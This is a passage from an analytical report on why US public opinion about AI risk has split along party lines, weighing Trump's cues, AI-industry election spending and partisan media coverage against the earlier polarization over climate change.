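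In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress added a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. States that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, The Conversation). Seventeen Republican governors opposed the measure. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove it.

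Later that month, the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opposed government regulation on the grounds that it would stop the United States from dominating AI, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By May 2026, the White House was seeking a federal framework for AI, and Democrats already opposed it, according to Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed an order asking AI developers to take voluntary steps, a milder approach than Biden's requirements.

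Trump became much more outspoken about AI in September 2026, when leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. He argued that slowing down would give China an advantage, the Los Angeles Times reported. In mid-September he predicted that AI would be "more good than bad by a lot" and said that people who did not want data centers in their communities were "stupid", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Favorite CNN Star Reveals His Latest Polling Disaster*. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. He had long used the same word for climate change.

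On September 29, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. AP-NORC finished interviewing for its September poll the day before, so the accord can't explain the 22-point partisan gap in that poll.

Democrats have been less consistent. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, called in December 2025 for a halt to new data centers. No Democrat seems to be as closely identified with AI risk as Gore was with climate change. If Democratic voters are reacting to one politician, it is more likely Trump.

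Republican voters have heard conflicting messages from their own side. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require companies to submit advanced AI systems for government evaluation. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. But the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, lists among current proposals her "TRUMP AMERICA AI Act", whose full title refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". This suggests she objected more to blocking state laws without a federal replacement than to a single national standard.

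### How many voters know where Trump stands

A cue can't influence people who have not noticed it. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, 2026, asked about Trump's handling of AI policy, what respondents thought was most important and what they thought Trump put first. The published results do not name the pollster. Their layout and description of methods closely match those of the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), from a January 2026 poll, so the institute probably conducted this one too. It specializes in polling on AI policy and emphasizes public support for regulation.

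| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Put safety first themselves | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Put innovation first themselves | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 3% | 28% | 9% |
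| Not sure what Trump puts first | 34% | 30% | 32% |

Republicans have firmer opinions about Trump as president than about his AI policy. On how he was doing his job, 77% approved, 23% disapproved and practically none were unsure, but on AI policy 42% were unsure. After 20 months of orders, plans and speeches in favor of faster development, only 42% thought he put innovation ahead of safety.

Most Republicans have not adopted Trump's priorities on AI. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first and only 28% thought Trump did, at least 45% put safety first without believing that he agreed. The question was crude, because few people like to say that safety is not their priority. But if Republicans were closely following Trump on AI, more than 18% of them should have chosen innovation.

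Democrats were much surer of their disapproval, though not necessarily because of anything Trump had said about AI. Since 86% disapproved of his AI policy and 34% were unsure what he put first, at least 20% disapproved of the policy without being sure of his top priority. Many of them probably judged it by their opinion of Trump, as Inglis did with Gore. That could still turn them against AI, but they would only need to know that Trump likes it.

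Other pollsters have found Trump's ratings on AI similarly poor. A September poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 23% of Americans thought he had handled AI well and 57% poorly, The Daily Beast reported. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% disapproved. The answer options may partly explain the higher figure, since 29% of the likely voters in *Trump and AI* chose "not sure".

AI looks far more partisan when survey questions name politicians than when they ask about its dangers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled various issues better than he had. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, compared with 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. In each party, 22% thought Harris would have done about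 the same as Trump on AI regulation, which the center attributes to the issue being new and party lines not being settled.

Republicans have followed Trump even less on regulation than on AI in general. A few weeks after the Action Plan came out, majorities of both parties in the University of Maryland survey favored all five proposals for regulating AI, after considering the argument that regulation could harm innovation. In June 2026, an AI Policy Institute poll found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Politico had found in May that Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Harris voters but still wanted government safeguards for the industry.

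### Whether opinion moved as the cues imply

Opinion moved in the direction that cues from Trump would predict. In Pew's surveys, Republicans became less concerned about AI and Democrats became more concerned. Views of AI companies also split along party lines, after being about equal in 2024. Two years later, Republicans had become more favorable and Democrats much less favorable, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026).

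The timing is less convincing evidence that Trump's statements reassured Republicans. Almost all of the fall in Republican concern in Pew's surveys came before the Action Plan, and part of it came while Trump was still a candidate, though the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order. In the year after the June 2025 survey, Trump published the plan, attacked state laws and campaigned for a federal framework, but Republican concern barely changed. Sampling error makes each yearly change uncertain, and the most loyal Republicans may have become less concerned earlier. But if his statements had this effect, one would expect a larger change in the year he made so many of them.

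*Support for AI Development* (2024) tracks opinion daily and compares the parties by month. Republican support for AI development overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Trump won the election and a month before he took office. This timing points to the election rather than anything he did in office. The paper suggests that support for powerful new technologies may depend on which party holds power. If so, voters' support could shift without their knowing Trump's views on AI.

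Democrats' concern about AI rose most between 2022 and 2023, when Biden was president and Republicans were growing more worried too. Neither following Biden nor rejecting Trump explains this rise well. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a simpler explanation, because it gave people in both parties their first real experience of the technology.

Democratic leaders do not seem to have caused the later rise either. Biden's order came out between Pew's 2023 and 2024 surveys, but concern among Democrats did not start rising again until after the 2024 survey. In Merkley and Stecula's account of climate change, voters react against a prominent opponent more than they follow their own leaders. With the parties reversed, that account would predict roughly this pattern.

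The cue explanation also partly fits the groups whose views changed. Almost all of the change in Pew's surveys came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who are more likely than moderates to care what party leaders think. But these two groups also disagree more about business and regulation, so their views might have diverged without any cues. A better test would compare people who follow political news with people who do not, as Tesler did on climate change.

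The growing worry about AI among independents is harder to explain, because they have no party leader to follow. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025. It rose by 13 points among liberals, 10 among Democrats and 11 among independents. Some independents may have been reacting against Trump, whom most of them dislike, and others were probably reacting to AI itself.

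It is too early to judge the effect of Trump's remarks in September 2026. In April 2025, Eichen and colleagues found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity, a gap of 7 points. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, a gap of 16 points, The Pulse of NH reported. But the pollsters were different, and a threat to humanity's future is a much looser idea than extinction. If Ipsos repeats its question and the gap widens, mainly because Republicans grow less worried, that would be much better evidence that the "hoax" remark mattered.

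### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have attached a party label or Trump's name to an AI policy and then measured support for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closest. Participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates, then answered questions including whether regulation should focus on safety or innovation and whether the development of powerful AI should stop immediately. This tests whether people excuse their own party for misusing AI, but the candidates took no position on AI that participants could follow or reject.

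*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, tested statements by real public figures. Voters agreed more with those by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. The three statements differed in both content and speaker, so the result could reflect either.

To separate the two, an experiment would need to keep the policy the same and change only the politician. All participants might read that Congress is considering mandatory safety tests for advanced AI. One group would see no politician's name, a second would read that Trump opposes the tests, and a third would read that Democratic leaders support them. Republicans would be following Trump if reading about his opposition made them less supportive than Republicans who saw no name, and Democrats would be rejecting him if it made them more supportive than Democrats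 who saw no name. The researchers should then ask participants how dangerous they think AI is, because a cue could change support for testing without changing beliefs about the risk.

Researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 45%. That is roughly 9,400 people across three versions and two parties. Detecting a 10-point shift would require only about 2,300 in total. A fourth version, in which Hawley and Blackburn support the tests while Trump opposes them, would show whether dissent within the party weakens his influence.

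Researchers would also need to ask participants beforehand what they thought Trump's position was, because someone who already knew it and changed their mind months ago might appear unaffected. Most people who follow politics have known for decades where the parties stand on climate change. On AI, more than half of Republicans still did not say in September 2026 that Trump put innovation first, so many of them could still hear his position for the first time in an experiment.

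## Industry money and interests

Party leaders often take cues on technical questions from the industries involved. On climate change, coal and oil companies gave politicians donations, arguments and jobs to defend. AI companies and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections, so something similar could be happening with AI. But some of that money supported candidates who want stricter rules, and the heads of several leading AI companies say publicly that their technology is dangerous.

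### How fossil fuel money fed the climate divide

Limits on carbon emissions would help almost everyone a little but hurt some companies a lot, and those companies usually organize better than the public. Oil and coal companies gave most of their political money to Republicans, and their workers were concentrated in regions such as the coalfields of West Virginia and Wyoming. A politician from one of those states who opposed a carbon tax could claim to be protecting local jobs.

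Opponents of environmental rules found it more effective to attack the evidence than the rules. According to *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states*, they learned this in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration attacked environmental regulation directly and provoked a backlash. *Foundations of climate change denial* describes an early study of 224 documents on global warming that 14 conservative think tanks posted from 1990 to 1997. The documents claimed that the evidence for warming was weak, that warming would be beneficial, and that policies to limit it would do more harm than good. This campaign began before strong partisans diverged in the autumn of 1997, so it passes the first of the three tests.

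Industry's share of the campaign's funding is harder to establish. A 2014 study by the sociologist Robert Brulle covers 91 organizations that opposed climate action, using financial records from 2003 to 2010. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year, according to Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate*. That total covers all of the groups' work, though people sometimes mistake it for the budget of climate denial. Many of the groups, such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, work on a wide range of subjects, and Brulle could not separate out what they spent on climate. He traced only about $64 million a year, roughly 7% of the total, to particular foundations, mostly conservative ones. Many donors held libertarian views and might have opposed carbon limits even with no stake in oil.

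In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, Farrell (2015) collected 40,785 texts by such organizations from 1993 to 2013, including press releases, blog articles and conference transcripts (World Economic Forum, 2015). The texts came from 164 organizations and ran to more than 39 million words, and the most important corporate donors were ExxonMobil and the Koch family foundations (Common Dreams, 2015). Farrell used software to sort the texts into themes, then compared groups with and without corporate funding. Funded groups gave growing attention to certain themes, such as the idea that climate change is a natural cycle. They also tended to coordinate their messages, while unfunded groups had no network for doing so, according to The NESS's *Scientific Consensus and Corporate Influence* (2015).

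Farrell measured polarizing language in documents, not a partisan gap among voters. He also could not tell whether donors changed what a group wrote or picked groups that were already writing it. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, a later study, calls the link between funding and topics a correlation. Its researchers tried to connect money to specific claims, but had only 14 observations after matching their texts with Brulle's funding data.

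There is good evidence that companies helped pay for organized doubt about climate change, but the evidence that this doubt divided voters by party rests mostly on timing. Party leaders were arguing about climate change at the same time, in 1997, and that could also explain the division.

### Who would lose from AI regulation

The money against AI regulation comes from very few people. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025. It supports a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on election filings, shows that the network had raised $80.8 million, including about $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and about $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

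How much these donors could lose depends on the rule. Burning oil releases carbon dioxide, so a strict limit on emissions threatens the product itself. Mandatory safety tests would raise an AI company's costs, but it could still sell its products. A long pause in development would be a much greater threat to companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers. Some rules could even help a company by burdening its rivals, and Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics suspect this of Anthropic.

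Local jobs shaped opinion on coal, but AI has no equivalent of the coalfields. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future's spending has clustered in Georgia, New York and Texas, where companies are building many data centers. But a finished data center employs few people, and many of its neighbors don't want it. Most of the leading developers' own staff work in and around San Francisco, one of the most Democratic parts of the country. If local jobs shaped opinion on AI as they did on coal, Democrats should be the ones defending the industry, but they are the ones who have grown more worried about AI.

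### Where the money went in 2026

Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, a network that favors stricter oversight of AI. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the network. Its parent organization, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic disclosed a $20 million gift in February 2026. By September, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News.

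The table shows what each network spent for and against candidates for Congress. The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed in late November. For Public First, the table combines the figures for its two partisan committees as of December 1, from the pages *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) in Transformer's tracker of election filings.

| Spending | Leading the Future | Public First |
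|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3M (28%) | $17.9M (68%) |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8M (50%) | $7.0M (27%) |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2M (22%) | $0 |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $1.4M (5%) |
| Total | $37.3M | $26.4M |

In these totals, opponents of regulation look Republican and supporters look Democratic, mostly because of a single Democratic primary. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, ran for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent $15.0 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him. He lost in June to another Democrat, so the contest could not have lost either party a seat. Excluding that race, 65% of Leading the Future's money and 62% of Public First's went to supporting Republicans.

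Leading the Future became more Republican during the year. By early July it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. About three-quarters of its later spending supported Republicans. More than half of that Republican spending was for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, if the network spent nothing on her before July. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the network's funders, distanced himself from it in October.

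The donors' personal giving is more partisan than the network's. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. This is closer to the oil industry's pattern, but it covers only four wealthy donors, and there is no similar pattern on Anthropic's side of the industry.

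Meta has concentrated on state elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Meta planned to put $45 million into a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into another for California. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker, counted only $1.9 million in Meta spending by June 22. Federal filings do not cover most state races, so they cannot show how Meta divided the rest by party.

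The networks' own totals are higher than those in the table. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The higher totals probably include spending on state races, gifts to other committees and issue advertisements. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the state's AI law, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

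Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First's Democrats did better than its Republicans, but voters generally favored Democrats that November. Graham lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points, although Leading the Future spent $5.2 million on her.

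The Florida governor's race shows how loosely the AI dispute followed party lines. Both networks advertised for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on him, but he still came out in favor of state AI regulation. Public First's advertisements cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

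Probably none of this changed what voters think about AI, since most of the advertisements did not mention it. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican committee promoted a House candidate as a "MAGA warrior" (Texas Public Radio, *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races*, 2026). Viewers learned only that he supported investment in technology to defeat China. The network copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, which had won races in 2024 by talking about whatever local voters cared about. Such spending can intimidate legislators or win their support, but it gives the public no new reason to think AI is safe, whereas the think tanks that disputed climate science were trying to change what people believed.

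Leading the Future also started too late to explain the fall in Republican concern in Pew's surveys, nearly all of which came before June 2025. The group did not exist until August. Democratic concern rose while the networks were spending, but Leading the Future was almost certainly not trying to raise it, and Public First spent most of its money in one district.

Companies may have influenced voters indirectly, through politicians. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, according to the Brennan Center. If such donations made him friendlier to the industry, and that then reassured Republicans, a poll would detect only his effect on Republicans.

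### Companies that warn about their own product

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed, according to the news agency ANI.

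Not everyone in the AI industry shares the concern about serious risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, though he had delayed a Meta model over safety concerns. Marc Andreessen, in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, dismissed the fear that AI would decide to kill people as a category error. So at least one of the largest donors against AI regulation denies the most serious risk, much as climate contrarians denied warming.

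OpenAI's chief executive endorses a slower pace, while its president, Greg Brockman, has been one of the two main funders of a network that fights regulation. The company says it is independent of the network, but the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that its global policy chief helped conceive it. Brockman was going to give the network another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, whereas Anthropic also supports state laws. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's opponents, and several of his employees gave six-figure sums.

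The main difference from climate change is that the people who build AI say it could be harmful. A conservative who doubted global warming in 1997 could cite many reports by think tanks with industry support, but anyone who says AI is harmless has to explain why its developers disagree. One possible explanation is that they exaggerate the risk, either to make their products sound powerful or to win rules that suit them. This argument could spread among Republicans if they came to see safety as Anthropic's business strategy, but it would appeal just as much to Democrats who distrust large companies.

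Developers' warnings may also raise concern in both parties. Axios attributes part of Americans' apprehension to AI executives' predictions of job losses. These predictions could help explain why Republicans in Pew's surveys stayed about as pessimistic about employment even as they became less concerned about AI in daily life.

### What oil companies did after accepting the science

Oil companies eventually accepted the science as well, but many kept resisting climate policy. In May 1997, months before the Kyoto conference, BP's chief executive, John Browne, said in a speech at Stanford that the possible link between emissions and warming was too serious to ignore. BP also left the Global Climate Coalition, the main industry lobby against the treaty. The industry was therefore already divided when strong partisans moved apart, and this did not keep them together.

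Public acceptance did not necessarily end private opposition. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a review of research, lists BP and Shell among the companies that took part for decades in disinformation about climate risks through trade associations and front organizations. ExxonMobil later backed a carbon tax with $1 million, which Inside Philanthropy's *Who's Funding the Climate Counter-Movement?* treats as tiny and self-serving. In 2021, Greenpeace UK secretly recorded an Exxon lobbyist calling the company's support for a carbon tax a talking point, because he did not expect Congress to pass one. Exxon said his comments did not represent its position.

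AI companies could behave the same way. A company can warn about extinction, ask for a federal law that Congress is unlikely to pass, and leave it to a separate network to fight existing state laws. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, also pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. The industry's record on bills is better evidence of whether it will accept regulation than its statements are.

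But the objection is stronger for policy than for public opinion. Most oil companies accepted the science only after think tanks had spent years disputing it, and by then many Republicans no longer needed Exxon's encouragement to doubt it. The leading AI developers affirmed the danger early, when few voters had firm views. In the autumn of 2025, large majorities in both parties still called AI risky. An industry that acknowledges the risk but opposes regulation would be more likely to divide the parties over regulation than over whether the danger exists, unless politicians deny the danger themselves, as Trump did when he called the warnings a hoax.

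### Whether opinion is sorting by company

Since the companies disagree so publicly, voters might take sides between them. The best evidence is the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of the reputations of well-known companies. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the difference was 12 points, according to Axios. Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats were 1 point apart. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

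These differences are in a reputation score, so they are not comparable with the partisan gaps in polls about AI risk. Anthropic's score also has no trend, because Harris first included the company in 2026, as The Washington Times noted. Harris asks people to rate companies they are familiar with, and far more people know ChatGPT than Anthropic, so Anthropic's raters may be an unusual group who use its products at work.

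OpenAI's widening partisan gap may have little to do with AI. Nvidia and Meta showed the same pattern, but so did TikTok and X, which most people think of as social media companies. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said big technology companies had leaned left in his survey for a decade and that the AI firms had all shifted to the right, "with the exception of Anthropic". Democrats may have turned against companies whose owners had grown close to Trump and lowered their opinion of OpenAI along with the rest.

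Democrats and Republicans have not divided much over Anthropic, although both had a clear partisan reason to. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. For now, then, one side of the industry has acquired a partisan reputation and Anthropic's side has not. Public First's large spending on Republican candidates may help to keep it that way, though few voters are likely to know who paid for the advertisements.

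## Partisan media

Voters get much of their information about politicians' and companies' positions on AI from the news, and Democrats and Republicans trust different outlets. For example, 58% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans trust CNN, according to Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*.

Partisan outlets can affect opinion by relaying politicians' positions, as when a viewer learns from Fox News what Trump thinks about AI. They can also shift opinion themselves through their tone and their choice of stories and guests. If outlets only relay positions, partisan media is hardly a separate driver, because viewers are reacting to the politician. But opinion could divide over a danger that no party leader has mentioned if the outlets' own choices matter too.

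Merkley and Stecula's climate study counted how often party leaders' positions appeared in the news, so it mostly measured how much the media relayed those positions. Other researchers have compared the channels themselves.

### Climate change on cable news

In *Climate on Cable*, Feldman, Maibach and colleagues (2012) examined coverage of climate change on Fox News, CNN and MSNBC in 2007 and 2008. Fox was more dismissive of climate change than the other two networks and interviewed a higher ratio of doubters to believers. It also accounted for nearly 70% of the climate airtime in the study, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2012), so its viewers heard a lot about global warming, much of it from people who doubted it.

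The researchers then compared viewers' beliefs using a 2008 survey. Fox viewers were more doubtful about climate change and CNN and MSNBC viewers more concerned, even after adjusting for party, Big Think reported. Republicans who watched CNN and MSNBC generally accepted that warming was happening and was a threat. Democrats believed in warming to about the same degree whether or not they watched Fox.

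The channels still differed several years later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science or Spin?* (2014) found misleading statements in 72% of Fox's segments on climate science in 2013, about a third of CNN's and 8% of MSNBC's. The group campaigns for action on climate change, so it is not neutral. More recently, researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people who used Fox and far-right media were less likely to believe that humans cause climate change, to feel threatened by it or to support a carbon tax, according to Penn Today's *Association found between media diet and science-consistent beliefs about climate change*.

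### Why viewing and belief go together

None of these comparisons shows that Fox changed anyone's mind, because people choose what to watch. Suppose 500 Republicans doubt climate change and 500 accept it. Of the doubters, 60% watch Fox because they like what they hear, while 40% of the believers watch it for other reasons. Fox's audience would then have 300 doubters and 200 believers, so 60% of viewers would be doubters, compared with 40% of non-viewers. A survey would find this 20-point difference even if the channel had no effect. Adjusting for party would not remove it, because everyone in the example is a Republican.

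People sort themselves among news outlets by ideology. *The 2014 walrus haul out* examined news coverage of walruses crowding ashore in October 2014, an event some researchers linked to melting sea ice. Some outlets covered the story much more than others, and people's ideology was related to which outlets they used and whether they saw the coverage.

One partial solution is to interview the same people more than once, as a study covering 2008 to 2011 did. It concluded that watching Fox reduced trust in climate scientists. But Popular Science's *Watching Fox News Increases Distrust In Climate Science* explains that the study's models measured only the effect of media on beliefs, not the reverse. People who were losing trust in scientists may have found Fox more appealing. Conservatives had also been losing faith in science since before Fox News launched in 1996.

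### Evidence from channel numbers

A better method uses channel numbers, which viewers did not choose. Fox News and MSNBC reached local cable systems in the late 1990s, and their channel numbers depended largely on which ones were free. Viewers tend to start with the lowest numbers, so a low number leads some people to watch a channel they would otherwise have missed. Fox's number was unrelated to how Republican an area had been in 1996, so if people were more doubtful about climate change where Fox had a low number, the area's earlier politics probably would not explain it.

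*Media Slant and Public Policy Views* (Djourelova, Durante and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an election survey in which about 129,000 people rated climate change on a five-point scale, from not occurring to needing immediate action. Where Fox's channel number was lower by one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas), people were 0.034 points less concerned. A lower channel number for MSNBC had the opposite effect, increasing concern by 0.026 points.

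The researchers then estimated the effect of watching Fox itself. One standard deviation more viewing lowered concern by 0.17 of a step (95% interval about 0.07 to 0.28), equivalent to one person in six moving down a step. The plain correlation between viewing and concern showed a difference of only 0.013. Djourelova and her colleagues suggest that channel numbers mainly affect viewers with weaker political views, who are easier to persuade. A channel's number also changes viewing only slightly, which makes the size of the effect hard to estimate.

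These estimates adjust for each person's party and ideology. If Fox also turned some viewers into Republicans, the adjustment hides part of its influence.

The study is good evidence that watching Fox made people less concerned about climate change, but it can't separate the effect of the channel's own slant from the effect of relaying Republican politicians' views. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4, to judge whether each prime-time segment was for or against stronger climate policy. A segment could count as "against" because either a host or a Republican senator attacked the policy.

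Responses to natural disasters suggest that interpretation matters. In *Experience, Narratives, and Climate Change Beliefs* (2024), Djourelova, Durante and colleagues found that after the same disaster, concern about climate change rose among liberals and fell among conservatives, widening the gap between them by 11–17%. Outlets on the left and right also gave conflicting accounts of climate change after disasters. This coverage may have contributed to the wider gap, but conservatives could also have heard similar arguments from politicians or friends.

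Cable news probably did more to deepen the climate divide than to start it. Fox News was only a year old, and still spreading to local cable systems, when strong partisans diverged in the autumn of 1997. Its growth fits the timing of the wider split in the mid-2000s much better. Talk radio was already popular in 1997 and could have had an earlier effect.

### How partisan outlets have covered AI

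Before ChatGPT, left-leaning outlets were more critical of AI. *Recognize the bias?* (Shaikh and Moran, 2024; first published online in 2022) analyzed 451 articles on facial recognition from 23 American outlets. Left-leaning outlets focused more on ethical problems with the technology, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about its benefits, such as helping the police, and about foreign governments abusing it.

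*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* found a similar difference in 7,840 articles about AI. Liberal-leaning outlets were more negative, apparently in part because they worried more that AI would magnify social biases. According to PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence than conservative* (2023), the articles ran from May 2019 to May 2021 and included any that mentioned "algorithm". Many of them may therefore have been about social media.

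Republicans were still more concerned about AI than Democrats in 2021, although conservative outlets covered it more favorably than liberal ones. Perhaps too few people were reading about AI for the coverage to affect opinion, but the mismatch is evidence against any simple link between an outlet's tone and its audience's views.

The most detailed study of AI risk coverage is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used an AI model to identify the harms each article described. The American sample has 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each type of harm, leaving out outlets nearer the center.

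| Type of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They warned that the government would make AI "woke" and complained that Google's Gemini had shown the founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets described a pregnant woman arrested because facial recognition had misidentified her, and mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color.

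Right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and losing control of civilization when they wrote about AI systems failing, while left-leaning outlets focused on unreliable chatbots. Conservative readers therefore did see the most extreme warnings about AI.

Allaham and his colleagues kept only articles that described some harm, so their percentages can't show which side was more alarmed overall. They also had only about 460 articles from right-leaning outlets, and their software could not collect articles behind paywalls.

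These differences in coverage may not explain the partisan gap in later polls. Right-leaning outlets paid the least attention to economic and environmental harm, and in the summer of 2026 Democrats and Republicans differed most over AI's effects on the environment and jobs. But in 2024, while these articles were still appearing, more Republicans than Democrats expected AI to cut jobs. Center-right outlets also covered economic and environmental harm more than any other group, at 40.2%. If coverage explains the later gap, Republicans who read center-right outlets should be more worried about jobs than those who read outlets further to the right.

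Two qualitative studies describe the coverage but don't measure it. CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) found that coverage of AI was similarly fearful on Fox and in The New York Times. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, argues that since ChatGPT's release Fox has presented AI risk mainly as a threat from China, overreach by "the Left" and a matter of individual responsibility. A viewer alarmed by Fox's coverage could still oppose safety rules for American companies.

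### Alarm and enthusiasm on the right

The examples below show the range of views in conservative media. They are not a sample and can't show which view is more common.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page by the conservative media watchdog MRC Free Speech America, reported in January 2025 that Trump had scrapped Biden's AI policies. In February it covered Vance's speech in Paris. Outlets that relay a politician's words still choose which ones their readers see, and although Vance had played down AI safety in the speech, the item highlighted his demand that AI "remain free from ideological bias".

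Fox has covered AI both favorably and critically. In *Media bias alert two different narratives one shared fear*, AllSides criticizes an article about a Trump executive order for using the phrase "US Will Win" and says Fox described a Democratic policy as "control". But on April 13, Macias (2026) told Fox's readers in *The AI you use every day is biased* that AI tends to lean left and quietly shapes how people think.

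Fox also publishes polls that make AI look unpopular. Ten days after Macias's article, it reported in Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) that 63% of voters thought AI hurt people's privacy and 13% thought it helped. On May 28, it reported in Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) that nearly 8 in 10 voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

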